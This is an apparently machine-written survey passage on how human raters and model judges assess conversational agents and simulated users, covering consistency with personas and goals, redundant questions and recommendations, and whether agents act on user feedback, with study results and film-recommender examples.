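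Researchers have since used such labels to make chatbots more consistent as well as to test them. *MoCoRP* (2025) describes several examples, including one system that learned to make contradictory replies less probable. A chatbot trained using a contradiction detector will score well when the same kind of detector evaluates it, which is one reason to keep using human raters.

### The other speaker's statements

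A chatbot is inconsistent with a user when it denies or misremembers what they said, not when it disagrees with them. If a user thinks *The Wolf of Wall Street* lasts ninety minutes, a good chatbot will correct them. ABC-Eval, a scheme for labelling a chatbot's turns one by one, has one label for when the chatbot contradicts itself and another for when it contradicts the user.

The user's mention of *Legends of the Fall* is a mistake about the conversation and doesn't suggest anything odd about the user's taste. A rater following the film form would therefore have more reason to mark it under context consistency than behavioural consistency. The agent made matters worse by offering "a more stylized experience" and ignoring the unexplained title.

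Raters can catch such mistakes only if they see both speakers. In *VISTA*, a toolkit for testing agents with simulated customers, Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026) showed four people only the customer's messages from each of 300 conversations and asked whether the customer was human. Those messages may be enough for judging style, but the raters would not notice if a customer misquoted the agent.

### An assigned persona

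Raters cannot judge whether a speaker fits a persona unless they have read the persona. Song, Yang and colleagues describe their simulated user's messages as "consistent with the assigned role", but their raters never saw the persona. The raters could judge only whether the user remained the same person throughout the conversation.

In *Ask or Answer*, Song, Anik and colleagues (2026) developed an agent that corrects health misinformation and tested it on social-media users simulated by a language model. Each user had one of three levels of health literacy and held a false belief firmly, hesitantly or with an open mind. The prompt told the model to let these traits show without stating them. Three doctoral students in health informatics then read 100 dialogues together with the assigned profiles. They gave each dialogue separate 1-to-5 scores for "persona accuracy", meaning how well the user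 matched the profile, and "persona consistency", meaning how well the user kept to it throughout.

Ratings averaged 3.87 for accuracy and 4.64 for consistency, and 14% of dialogues got full marks for accuracy, against 67% for consistency. Agreement between raters was similar on both, at about 0.7 after correction for chance, so there is no sign that they found one question much vaguer than the other. Most of the simulated users seem to have kept the same persona throughout, but it didn't quite match their profile, which consistency scores alone would not have shown.

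The rubric doesn't completely separate the two criteria. It reserves the lowest consistency score for a user who "frequently contradicts the assigned profile" and shifts abruptly. A user who played the same wrong person throughout would contradict the profile without shifting abruptly. Judging by the gap in the scores, the raters paid more attention to the shifts.

A persona may even require a speaker to contradict themselves. For example, a user with an open-minded persona should give up a false belief when the agent produces good evidence. A rater who hasn't seen the persona might notice only that the user said one thing in turn 1 and the opposite in turn 4, and not realize that the change was intended.

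A persona can also contradict itself. In *ComperDial*, Wakaki, Mitsufuji and colleagues (2024) built personas by combining randomly chosen details, which could produce a 25-year-old who had worked for one company for twenty years. They corrected such contradictions before anyone played the personas. Otherwise, raters would have blamed the speaker for a contradiction already in the instructions.

### When there is no persona to show

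Some simulated users have no written persona, because their developers build them from a real person's chat history. It is hard to tell from a conversation about fixing a spreadsheet whether its author is assertive or quick to anger. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, therefore use the simulated user's description of itself as the reference for judging consistency.

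The simulated user fills in an 18-item personality questionnaire covering six traits, such as assertiveness and intellectual curiosity. It does this five times with the items in different orders, and the researchers take the median score for each trait. It then answers 30 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and 18 open questions. Each multiple-choice option has a preset score, and a model judge scores the open answers. Consistency is the correlation between the six self-reported scores and the six scores from these answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the traits with the highest self-reported scores also score highest in the answers.

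For users built from two public collections of chats, the average correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, depending on the language model and how the researchers presented the person to it. A written profile extracted from the chat generally gave higher correlations than the raw chat. Zhang and colleagues warn that higher correlations may not mean greater realism. The profile might bring out scattered clues about the person, or it might discard their quirks and leave a simpler character that is easier to play.

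They also tried the method on 75 fictional characters and public figures whose personalities members of a website had voted on. When the language models had only raw dialogue, behaviour had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.78 with self-description, but only 0.47 to 0.55 with the public votes. As with the health dialogues, the simulated users matched their own self-descriptions better than they matched the people they were meant to be. Part of the gap arises because the votes are a rough measure of personality and the same model produced both the self-description and the behaviour.

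Still, both references ranked five ways of presenting a persona in essentially the same order, so the method looks useful for choosing between versions of a simulator. No human raters took part, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that a high score makes a simulated user lifelike. The method also doesn't examine conversations, so a simulated user whose answers match on all 66 items could still contradict itself about animation in the middle of a chat.

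### A goal

A goal is easier to show to raters than a personality because it usually fits in a sentence, such as returning an item or finding out why a practice exam won't start. For *VISTA*, two graduate students read 300 conversations between simulated customers and either a shopping agent or an agent that supports students taking exams. They were shown the customer's goal and scored the customer's messages from 1 to 3, where 1 meant the customer frequently contradicted, ignored or drifted from the goal and 3 meant full consistency.

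Lu and colleagues compared three simulators. One looked up account information through software tools, another clicked through web pages, and the third could do both. Their average scores were 2.60, 2.60 and 2.63 with the shopping agent, and 2.36, 2.16 and 2.38 with the exam agent. The third simulator scored highest with both agents, but its lead over the tools-only version was tiny compared with the variation between conversations. The two raters agreed less on how conversations ranked for goal consistency than for coherence or human-likeness.

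The definition of the middle score explains some of the difficulty. Raters were to give a 2 for minor inconsistencies, omissions or "unnecessary deviations". A customer who asks about gift cards while returning a kettle has deviated from the goal without contradicting it, and real customers often do this. Raters might disagree about whether to take off a mark for the digression, and a simulator that never digressed would get a better score.

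A model judge also assessed goal consistency by judging, yes or no, whether the customer's messages pursued the goal "without contradicting or abandoning it". On conversations with the exam agent, its answer was yes 97.8% of the time for the tools-only simulator, 99.7% for the web-page simulator and 100% for the combined one. Human raters gave the combined simulator an average of 2.38, so at least 31% of their ratings were below full marks. The judge also rated the web-page simulator above the tools-only one, while the human raters did the opposite. That reversal could be chance, since the human study had 50 conversations per simulator, but it does not fit well with Lu and colleagues' conclusion that their measures "align closely with human judgments".

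The model judge had one advantage over the human raters because it assessed three kinds of consistency separately. One prompt gave it the goal, another the customer's profile, and a third the facts the customer was supposed to know. With the exam agent, the combined simulator scored 96.1% for knowledge, its lowest score of the three. From the separate scores, a developer would learn something a single question about consistency could not have shown, that the customer occasionally invented or contradicted facts while sticking to its goal.

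### A hidden preference

Ryu and colleagues' simulated users each have a fixed taste in films, represented by the hidden vector, and all their choices and requests follow from it with some randomness. But the user in the sample conversation sounds as if their taste changes, probably mainly because users in this simulator make relative requests, which the rewriting turns into general statements.

For an attribute such as "stylised", the simulator estimates how much of it the user's ideal film would have and how much a given film has. The probability that the user asks for more is

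P(more) = Φ((ideal − film) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability, and σ sets how erratic the user is. Suppose the user's ideal film scores 6 out of 10 for stylisation and σ is 2. After a film that scores 3, the user asks for something more stylised with a probability of Φ(1.5), or 93%. After a film that scores 9, the probability is only 7%, so the user nearly always asks for something less stylised. The taste is the same in both cases, and only the film has changed.

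The template versions keep these comparisons. In one, the user asks for "a less unique story" than *Silver Linings Playbook* and, two turns later, for something less mainstream than *The King's Speech*. The requests are compatible because many films lie between those two. The rewritten version turns the comparisons into general tastes that seem to clash. The user first wants "a more conventional storyline", with no mention of *Silver Linings Playbook*, and later enjoys "exploring less mainstream options".

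Gemini Ultra had instructions to keep each user message consistent with the earlier ones, but the reasons it had to add seem to have caused most of the contradictions. In another dialogue, the user finds "exaggerated stories less enjoyable" and in the next turn finds "realistic stories less appealing". Ryu and colleagues used that dialogue as the example for other language models to follow. The sample on the rating form has the same flaw. A user can want something less sentimental than *Who Framed Roger Rabbit?* and more stylised than *Legends of the Fall*, but the added comments about animation clash.

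A rater would therefore be right to call the sample user inconsistent in this conversation, but a developer should not conclude from that rating that the underlying choices were inconsistent. To fix the problem, the developer would need to change the rewriting instructions, perhaps by requiring the user to keep each comparison and give a reason only when it applies to that film.

Judging the choices themselves would require a different study. Raters can't interpret a list of 128 numbers, but each simulated user is based on a real MovieLens member who had rated at least 50 films. Researchers could show raters ten films that this person loved and ten they hated, then ask whether the simulated user's choices fit. Raters would have to tolerate some misses, because the simulator deliberately lets users sometimes pick the film they should like less, as real people do.

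### The topic

Staying on topic is different from avoiding contradictions. A user who asks for comedies, says they hate comedies, then asks for more comedies has stayed on topic but contradicted themselves, which belongs under behavioural consistency on the film form. If the user suddenly asks about train times, they have changed the subject without contradicting anything, and that belongs under context consistency.

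Early work on automatic detection blurred this distinction. *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment* (2019) also used Persona-Chat conversations and the three inference labels, but it labelled any appropriate, on-topic reply "entailment". For example, "I had pasta" is an appropriate reply to "What did you eat?", although it doesn't follow logically from the question. The "contradiction" examples combined real contradictions from a general collection with ungrammatical strings of random words from the conversation. A program trained on these examples could score well by recognising relevant replies and rejecting gibberish, without getting better at detecting when speakers contradict themselves.

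*AGENTHABIT*'s raters scored "contextual appropriateness" separately from self-consistency, and the averages were close, at 4.68 and 4.57. *ComperDial*'s raters considered consistency, persona consistency, coherence, fluency, engagingness and humanness, but gave one overall score from 1 to 5. Their agreement was respectable, at 0.56 for single turns and 0.62 for whole dialogues. But, as with the single scale in Manzoor and colleagues' film study, a low score does not show which quality was poor.

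## Redundancy: repeated questions, recommendations and information

Raters have to check for repetition separately from consistency, because an agent that asks the same question five times has not contradicted itself. They also have to decide whether the repetition served a purpose, since people sometimes repeat themselves for good reasons.

| What comes up | Redundant | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| The same words | The agent opens all seven of its messages with "Great choice!" | The agent reads back the date and seats before booking cinema tickets |
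| The same question, reworded | "What are you in the mood for?", then "What sort of film do you fancy?" | The user skipped the question the first time |
| A question the user has already answered | The user mentions having 90 minutes, and the agent later asks how long the film can be | The user has since said the children are in bed, so there may be more time |
| The same recommendation | The agent suggests *Tangled* again after the user turned it down | A niece who loves animation is coming over, so the agent returns to *Tangled* |
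| Background information | The user asks how long a film is and gets the director's life story | The agent briefly describes a film the user has never heard of |

A question is redundant if the user has already volunteered the answer, even if the agent asks it only once. Unwanted background can also waste the user's time without repeating anything, such as a director's life story that the user hasn't heard before. A rater looking for repetition would let that background pass, while one looking for redundancy might not.

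### When repetition is useful

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers should give no more information than a conversation requires. Many computational models of dialogue turned this into a rule against telling people what they already know. *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue* challenges that rule with a conversation between a radio host and a caller in which some remarks add no new information. Speakers know only part of what the other person believes and wants, so they need evidence that they have understood each other. When an agent says "So that's two tickets for Friday at 7:40?", the user learns nothing new but can catch a mistake before paying.

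Some recent rubrics spell out exceptions of this kind. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, faults an agent for restating details it has already given, unless the user asked to hear them again. The agent may give a final recap, and it may ask again for a confirmation code that speech recognition garbled. If it gives several recaps, only the last is exempt.

*TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar rule for AI doctors in simulated online consultations. A repeated question is a fault only if the patient clearly answered it in an earlier turn, has said nothing since that could change the answer, and is given no reason for the repetition. A doctor can therefore ask about fever again once the patient reports feeling worse. Saying "let me confirm again" counts as giving a reason, so an agent could avoid the fault by adding that phrase to every repeated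 question.

### Three ways to ask raters about it

In *What makes a good conversation?*, See, Roller and colleagues (2019) had people chat with a partner and then answer the question "How repetitive was this user?" The possible answers were "Repeated themselves over and over", "Sometimes said the same thing twice" and "Always said something new".

ABC-Eval, the turn-by-turn labelling scheme from *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022), has a label for a response that "inappropriately repeats information presented earlier in the dialogue". Ryu and Ghavamzadeh asked whether their film conversation "does not have any redundancy because the agent does not keep asking similar questions", and the same sentence also mentioned repeated recommendations.

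Suppose an agent asks again what kind of film the user would like, although the user has already answered. See and colleagues' raters would probably choose the middle answer. Under ABC-Eval, a strict rater might not apply the label, because a question doesn't present information, while a more lenient rater would. On the film form, the rater could justify either answer.

See and colleagues' question is the easiest to answer, but the score doesn't show what the speaker repeated or whether it mattered. An agent that read back a booking would lose a point for having "said the same thing twice". ABC-Eval avoids this penalty by including the word "inappropriately", but each rater must then decide what is appropriate. Its label also applies to a particular turn, so a researcher can go back and read that turn.

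### What a "no" means on the film form

Ryu and Ghavamzadeh's question is the hardest to interpret. A rater who answers "no" may mean that the agent kept asking similar questions, that it repeated a recommendation, or both. Another rater may have noticed a different kind of redundancy, such as long film descriptions, and answered "no" because the conversation was not free of "any redundancy". The word "because" also complicates the question by making it partly about why redundancy was absent.

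The question's negative wording could also confuse raters. Asked whether a conversation "does not have any redundancy", someone who found none could reply "No, it doesn't", which counts as a complaint on the form. Even rare misreadings would matter because so few answers were "no". If one rater in a hundred made this mistake, it would account for nearly a fifth of the "no" answers even on the lowest-rated of the eight criteria.

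Asking raters for turn numbers partly fixes these problems. Each of the agent's turns either asks a question or recommends films, so the turns a rater lists usually show which fault they mean. A rater who answered "no" by mistake would have no turns to list. Ryu and Ghavamzadeh could have used the turn numbers to separate the faults and discard the misreadings, but their table gives only the share of positive answers.

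A question is redundant when the agent already has the answer, which makes "similar questions" also a poor description of the fault. The agent in this study has only two types of question, so its questions nearly always resemble each other. "Do you want something funnier than this?" can be worth asking about two different films if the agent learns something different from each answer.

A better form would use separate items:

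| Item | What raters should not count |
|---|---|
| Does the agent ask for something the user has already told it? | Questions where the answer was unclear or may have changed |
| Does the agent recommend a film it has already recommended? | Films the user asked to reconsider, or that suit a new request |
| Does the agent repeat information it has already given? | Confirmations, and answers to a user who asked again |
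| Does the agent give background information the user has no use for? | Short descriptions that help the user choose |
| Does the agent use the same phrases so often that they become tiresome? | Film titles and other words that are hard to avoid |

For each item, raters would enter the turn numbers or tick "none", so that reporting a fault takes little more effort than reporting none. The first item covers reworded questions as well as exact repeats. Raters should mostly agree on the first three items, which are close to matters of fact. They will probably disagree more about which background is useless and which phrases are tiresome, and keeping those items separate prevents that disagreement from affecting the results for the others.

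Some judgements may need more than two options. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) scores questions to doctors from 0 to 5 by how likely the answer is to be on record already. "Was a follow-up scheduled?" scores 5 when the draft notes already list one. This scale suits cases where the user has only hinted at an answer, though raters have to remember that a high score is bad.

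### The 2019 experiment on repetition

See and colleagues studied how much repetition, among other behaviors, affects people's enjoyment of a chatbot. Their chatbot was a small neural network, far weaker than current language models. They trained it on 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and replies, then on the Persona-Chat conversations between people playing short personas. It composed each reply word by word with beam search, keeping the 20 most probable partial replies at each step.

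Without further controls, about 47% of this chatbot's word pairs had already appeared in its own earlier messages, compared with about 5% in human conversations. It also sometimes repeated itself within a message or copied its partner, but repetition across messages was by far the most severe.

To reduce it, See and colleagues adjusted the score of each possible next word:

score = score so far + log P(word) + w × f(word)

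P(word) is the probability the network assigns to the word. The value of f(word) is 1 if the word would complete a word pair from one of the chatbot's earlier messages, and 0 otherwise. The weight w sets the penalty for repeating a pair. A weight of −3.5 has the same effect as dividing the word's probability by about 33, and a weight of minus infinity bans repeated pairs.

The study compared 28 versions of the chatbot, some of which also differed in how specific their replies were, how many questions they asked or how closely they followed the user's last message. More than 100 crowdworkers rated each version, which implies over 2,800 conversations, and others rated conversations with a person. Each worker chatted for six turns, because fewer would not have been enough to judge repetitiveness, and then answered eight questions about the partner. See and colleagues adjusted the scores for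 how harsh or lenient each rater was.

| Partner | Repeated word pairs | Avoiding repetition (1–3) | Enjoyment (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no penalty | 46.9% | 2.08 | 2.29 |
| Penalty of −0.5 | 19.7% | 2.62 | 2.54 |
| Penalty of −1.25 | 4.6% | 2.78 | 2.82 |
| Penalty of −3.5 | 0.8% | 2.83 | 2.93 |
| Ban on repeated pairs | 0% | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Penalty of −3.5 and ban on repeated content words | 0.7% | 2.86 | 2.82 |
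| Person | 4.7% | 2.79 | 3.04 |

The percentages come from a standard set of test conversations, not from the chats that people rated. Both ratings improved greatly as repetition fell to the human level. Reducing repetition further brought no clear benefit, since each score has an uncertainty of about 0.1 and the remaining differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

The penalties also cut the share of messages with a question from 81% to about half in the strictest versions, and made replies more closely related to what the user had just said. The closer replies may explain some of the gain in enjoyment. The drop in questions probably doesn't, because a version that asked a question in nearly every message but rarely repeated itself still scored 2.74.

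The chatbot seemed more human when it repeated itself less, but still far less human than real people. Workers judged whether their partner was a bot or a person on a scale from 1 to 4. The chatbot scored 1.71 with no penalty and 2.40 with the penalty and the content-word ban, while real people scored 3.35. A further version could not copy word pairs from its partner or repeat them within a message. Its humanness score rose modestly to 2.62 and its enjoyment score to 2.97, while its repetition score barely changed, from 2.86 to 2.87. This fits the wording of the repetition question, which asked whether the partner "repeated themselves" rather than whether they repeated the user.

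See and colleagues concluded that repetition was by far the biggest problem for simple chatbots of this kind. That result is mainly of historical interest because current models rarely repeat half of their word pairs, though they can still ask for the same thing again in different words.

### Repeated questions from current models

*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that people notice repetition. Five AI interviewers, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, interviewed 450 people about weight management, Asian American identity and politics, or the use of AI at work. Participants rated the experience from 1 to 5, and the researchers then read the eight lowest-rated transcripts for each interviewer.

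Repetitive questioning was the most common failure in those transcripts. Some interviewers, especially InterviewGPT, tended to repeat a question when the answer was insufficient. One participant complained, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question." Simulated participants made similar complaints, which suggests that simulated users can help developers find this fault before real people encounter it.

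The study is good evidence that repeated questions irritate people, but participants rated the interview as a whole, not its repetitiveness. The researchers looked for causes only among the worst interviews, so the analysis can't show how often people tolerated repetition in interviews they liked. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) also lists repetitive questions among the problems with an AI interviewer.

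In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026), five annotators labeled 1,080 turns from 36 meetings and debates, some real and some simulated by GPT-4.1. They used one label for unnecessarily repeating earlier information and another for being long-winded without adding much. On average, each annotator flagged about 18 turns for repetition and 10 for long-windedness.

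The annotators agreed only weakly about which conversations had more repetition or long-windedness. The average rank correlation between one annotator's counts and the others' was 0.37 for repetition and 0.20 for long-windedness, where 1 would mean the same ranking. The definition of unnecessary repetition may have contributed to the disagreement. In its example, one person says "I will bring the documents" and another asks "So you will bring the ...", which many people would call a sensible check.

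Kamoi and colleagues also argue that a realistic simulation should contain about as much repetition as human conversation. A simulated user that never repeats itself may get a perfect score for non-redundancy but imitate a person poorly. When an agent asks the same question twice, a realistic user may have to give the same answer twice, and raters should not penalize the user for that.

For the strongest current models, Zhu and colleagues report figures from model judges instead of human raters. Depending on the AI doctor, between 2% and 13% of consultations contained a redundant question under their strict rule. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash had the highest rate and also asked the most questions, about 27 per consultation. Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting asked nearly as many, about 24, but repeated itself in only 6% of consultations.

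Even with a strict rule, verdicts on individual cases can be uncertain. Zhu and colleagues had the same consultations with Gemini 4 Argon judged three times. The share flagged was stable, averaging about 3.6%, but the judge changed its verdict on about 6% of the consultations. These figures imply that it flagged at most about 1.5% of them every time.

### Were the film descriptions redundant?

Ryu and Ghavamzadeh attribute the rewritten conversations' narrow lead on redundancy to added background information, although their question to raters did not ask about such information. They write that raters gave no open-ended feedback in this part of the study, even though the published form has an optional comment box, so their explanation is a guess about what the raters were thinking.

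Raters could read the pair of conversations on the form carefully and still disagree. In the template version, the agent says "These are 2 movies you might like" three times, and the user replies "No. I don't like them" each time. The rewritten version avoids these stock sentences, but its last three turns all mention something "relatable". A rater bothered by stock phrases would choose the rewritten version, one bothered by extra descriptions would choose the template, and one who followed the definition would answer "About the same".

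Whether a description is redundant also depends on what the user already knows. The rewritten agent calls *Aliens* "a classic sci-fi action movie", which helps someone who has never heard of it but is useless to a fan. Third-party raters can't tell whether the user knows the film, so they probably judge by whether they know it themselves. If they were asked whether the description would help someone who doesn't know the film, they would at least all be imagining the same user.

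### What simple counts catch and miss

A computer can find some repetition without raters. The rewriting instructions required the agent to give every film's title and year, so a short program could search all 100,000 published film dialogues for identical recommendations. It would miss near-repeats, such as suggesting the sequel to a film the user has just rejected, and it would also flag an agent that returned to a film for a good reason. Raters could then focus on the flagged cases and judge whether the repetition was useful.

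Counting repeated phrases is less reliable. See and colleagues found that their penalty for repeated word pairs made the chatbot ask fewer questions than intended, because many questions contain pairs such as "do you" and "what is". A ban on repeated content words is even stricter, since it would allow a chatbot to say "comedy" only once in a conversation.

*Measuring Conversational Fluidity in Automated Dialogue Agents* (Vella, Poesio and colleagues, 2019) found almost no relation between phrase counts and human ratings, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.07. However, it reports correlations only for repetition within a message and for copying the partner, not for repetition across messages, which was the most harmful kind in See and colleagues' chatbot. The ratings of whole conversations were also overall scores, which depend on much more than repetition.

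A program can detect reworded repetition by comparing the meanings of sentences instead of their words. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses a model that represents each sentence's meaning as a list of numbers, and counts a sentence as reused if its similarity to any sentence from an earlier turn is above 0.8. The paper also counts four-word sequences that have appeared before. Both measures tend to rise as a conversation gets longer because there is more earlier text to match, so a fair comparison needs conversations of similar length.

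*Useless but Safe?* (2026) uses a checklist of useful points and credits each point only once. Where users clarified their intentions, the redundancy rate rose from 36% at turn 4 to 77% at turn 12. Part of this rise comes from the checklist, because a model that has already covered most of the points has few left to add.

Measures of wording and meaning can miss other habits, such as repeating a conversational tactic. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) examined how often a supporter who used a tactic in one message used it again in the next. The probability was 0.50 to 0.56 for the language models, all of them several years old, and 0.27 for humans. The usual overlap measures did not reveal this difference. A film agent that praises the user's taste before every suggestion would have the same habit, even if the compliments varied.

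*OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent with long-term memory keeps bringing up the same facts about a user across separate requests. For example, an agent might mention someone's love of westerns when recommending a film, then a holiday, then a birthday present. Each answer could look thoughtful on its own, so a rater who saw only one would not notice the repetition.

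## Following the user's feedback: whether later turns act on what the user said

An agent can avoid repeating itself and still ignore everything the user says. The user's feedback may be a request ("something funny"), a correction ("I meant the original, not the remake") or a rejection ("not that one"). To judge whether the agent acted on it, a rater has to make four decisions, usually without noticing:

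1. **What did the user want?** People often hint. "My daughter will be watching too" is a request for a suitable film, although it doesn't sound like one.
2. **How long does it apply?** "Nothing over two hours" probably holds for the whole evening, while "not that one" may concern a single film.
3. **What is the agent's next relevant act?** It may not be the next message. If the user asks for a comedy and the agent first checks whether subtitles are all right, the rater has to wait for the recommendation.
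4. **Did the agent change its choice, or only its wording?** An agent that replies "Here's something funny" and recommends a tragedy has changed only its wording.

Raters can disagree at any of these steps, and a single yes or no does not show where.

### A user who wants something light

In one sample conversation that Ryu and Ghavamzadeh published, the user wants something less romantic than *My Best Friend's Wedding*. The agent offers two "non-romantic options": *The Basketball Diaries*, a gritty drama about drug addiction, and *Hot Shots!*, a military satire. The user has no interest in intense dramas and asks for "something lighthearted". The agent asks the user to choose between two comedies, *Beverly Hills Cop II* and *Take the Money and Run*, and the user picks the first. Finally, the agent recommends *The Revenant*, "a gripping survival drama", and *How the Grinch Stole Christmas!*,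 "a heartwarming animated classic", and the user chooses the second.

| Step | In this conversation | Where raters could differ |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wanted | Something lighthearted, and no intense dramas | Whether the user has also turned down *Hot Shots!*, which is lighthearted |
| How long it applies | To the end, since the user mentions it again in both later turns | Hardly at all |
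| The next relevant act | The choice between two comedies, or the two recommendations after it | Whether asking about two films counts as responding to the request |
| Choice or wording | Both comedies fit, and so does the *Grinch*, but *The Revenant* does not | Whether one suitable film out of two is enough |

A rater who has seen none of these films can judge only from the agent's descriptions. The two comedies seem to respond directly to the request. "Gripping survival drama" should raise a doubt, but the other film sounds ideal and the user is happy with it, so this rater could reasonably say that the agent followed the user's feedback. A rater who has seen *The Revenant* knows that a bear mauls the hero, who then has to watch his son die. Recommending it to someone who wants light entertainment suggests that the agent ignored the request, so this rater could just as reasonably answer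 "no".

The two raters would disagree more about another published conversation, in which the user chooses *Bad Santa* because they enjoy dark comedies. The agent replies, "Considering your preference for dark comedies, you might enjoy these selections", and the first selection is *Sophie's Choice*, a film about a mother at Auschwitz who has to choose which of her children will live. The film is a very poor match for the request, but the agent has repeated the request almost word for word, so a rater who doesn't know the film has good reason to answer "yes".

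### Why the agent recommended *The Revenant*

The recommender chose *The Revenant*, and the language model only reworded the message that offered it.

The recommender starts with a range of possible tastes for the user, each with a probability. After every reply it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(taste | replies) ∝ P(taste) × P(first reply | taste) × P(second reply | taste) × …

A taste therefore becomes more probable if someone who had it would be likely to reply as the user did. Suppose the user must love either light films or serious films, and the recommender starts by treating the two as equally likely. Someone who loves light films would ask for something less serious than *The Basketball Diaries* 90% of the time, and someone who loves serious films would do so 20% of the time. Once the user makes that request, the probability that they love light films rises from 50%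 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%.

The recommender draws one taste at random from the updated range and picks the two films that score highest for it. In the simplified example, it would still choose films for a lover of serious drama 18% of the time, even after fully accounting for the user's reply. The real system represents a taste with 128 numbers, so a film can also score highly for reasons unrelated to how serious it is.

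The recommender also received a weaker request than the one raters read. In the template version, the user rejects both films and asks for something "less serious than The Basketball Diaries". The rewritten version drops the rejection and asks for something lighthearted instead. Many films are less serious than a drama about heroin without being lighthearted, but *The Revenant* is a poor answer to either request.

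The developer can't tell from a rater's "no" whether the recommender missed the feedback, took it into account but made an unlucky draw, or never received the request in the form the rater read.

### Attention, understanding, adaptation and progress

Researchers often combine four questions about feedback, even though the answers can differ: whether the agent attended to the user, whether it understood, whether it adapted, and whether it made progress over the whole conversation.

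Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CRS-Que*, put the first three to users separately. Their questionnaire is for people who have just used a conversational recommender. Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Navigating User Experience of ChatGPT-based Conversational Recommender Systems*, print a short version with 18 statements, one for each quality:

- Eight are about the recommendations and the conversation: accuracy, novelty, explanations, how easy it was to state likes and dislikes, response quality, attentiveness, understanding and adaptability.
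- Six are about broader impressions: usefulness, ease of use, control, transparency, humanness and rapport.
- Four are about trust, satisfaction, and whether the person would use the chatbot often or try what it recommended.

The first three wordings in the table below come from this questionnaire, and the last comes from the film form. The failures are invented replies to a user who says "Nothing as heavy as that, please".

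| Question | How an agent could fail | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Did it attend? | It moves on to its next question as if the user had said nothing | "The chatbot paid attention to what I was saying." |
| Did it understand? | It takes "heavy" to mean long, and offers a short tragedy | "I found that the chatbot understood what I wanted." |
| Did it adapt? | It says "Something lighter, of course" and offers *The Revenant* | "I felt I was in sync with the chatbot." |
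| Did it make progress? | It offers a comedy, then another tragedy two turns later | The agent "seems to get more understanding" over the turns |

"In sync" is a strange way to ask about adaptation, since people can feel in sync with a chatbot that is merely pleasant. An earlier version of the questionnaire, in *Key Qualities of Conversational Recommender Systems* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021), had two more statements for this quality: that the chatbot "adapts continuously to my preferences" and that it learns them. When 173 people rated a music chatbot, their answers to all three statements were strongly correlated. "In sync" was very slightly the best single indicator of what the three had in common, which may be why the short version kept it. "Adapts continuously to my preferences" would be a better statement for measuring whether an agent acted on feedback.

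The difference matters for Zhang and Chen's own results. They had 100 people use ChatGPT to find five books and five jobs. Half could start with a ready-made message telling ChatGPT to ask questions one at a time and adjust its recommendations to the answers. This group gave higher ratings for adaptability, and the message helped more with jobs than with books, where ratings of accuracy went down. ChatGPT may well have adapted better, but a steady rhythm of questions and answers could also make people feel in sync with it, whether or not the recommendations improved.

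The 2021 study also examined which qualities went with wanting to use the chatbot again. People who rated its adaptability and understanding highly tended to feel more in control, and those who felt in control tended to trust it and want to keep using it. Jin and colleagues describe these links as influences, but everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, and people who liked the chatbot may have rated it highly on every question.

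All of these statements are meant for participants to rate. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) gave similar statements to third-party raters in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* and found that ratings of attentiveness and adaptability were positively correlated.

Ryu and Ghavamzadeh wrote their questions for third-party raters but did not separate the qualities as clearly. For attribute consistency, raters judge whether the conversation "demonstrates abilities for the agent to follow user's responses" and tailor its recommendations. An agent can demonstrate an ability by using it once, and the agent in the light-film conversation arguably does so with the two comedies and the *Grinch*. A rater could therefore answer "yes" while thinking *The Revenant* was a terrible suggestion.

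Progress concerns the whole conversation, so an agent can adapt to each request without making progress. If a user asks for a short film, then a funny one, then an old one, the agent might offer a short tragedy, a three-hour comedy and a silent war epic. Each film suits the latest request, but the agent disregards the earlier ones. Ryu and Ghavamzadeh's definition of progress is demanding because it requires understanding to improve "with each interaction". But the question on the form is only about the trend. The user who wanted a light film ends up with a suitable one, so most raters would probably see progress, even though the last pair includes one of the bleakest films in the conversation.

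### Scoring how an agent handles a correction

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tested spoken agents that can listen and talk at the same time. A speech model acted as examiner, playing the user and working through a series of goals, such as booking a table, giving the number of guests and asking for a window seat. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read the transcript and scored the agent from 1 to 5.

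For "multi-turn instruction following", an agent gets 5 if it "fully captures all instructions", keeps track of the context and accurately confirms the key details. It gets 3 if it carries out some instructions but forgets others, and 1 if it fails at even the basic ones. Because the scale combines understanding, action and confirmation, an agent that booked the right table without reading back the details might lose a point, even though many diners wouldn't notice the omission.

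Conversations with corrections also received a separate score, which more closely follows the steps a rater must take. Lin and colleagues give the example of a customer who orders a cold coffee and then wants it hot. The replies below are invented to fit their scale.

| Score | What happened to the correction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The agent noticed it, acknowledged it and fully applied it | "Hot, then." The final order is a hot coffee. |
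| 4 | The agent acknowledged it but did not clearly apply it | "Hot, then." The final order is "one coffee". |
| 3 | The agent acknowledged it but did not respect it | "Hot, then." The final order is a cold coffee. |
| 2 | The agent noticed it but did not clearly acknowledge it | "Right, and what size?" |
| 1 | The agent did not notice it | The agent carries on reading out the price of a cold coffee. |

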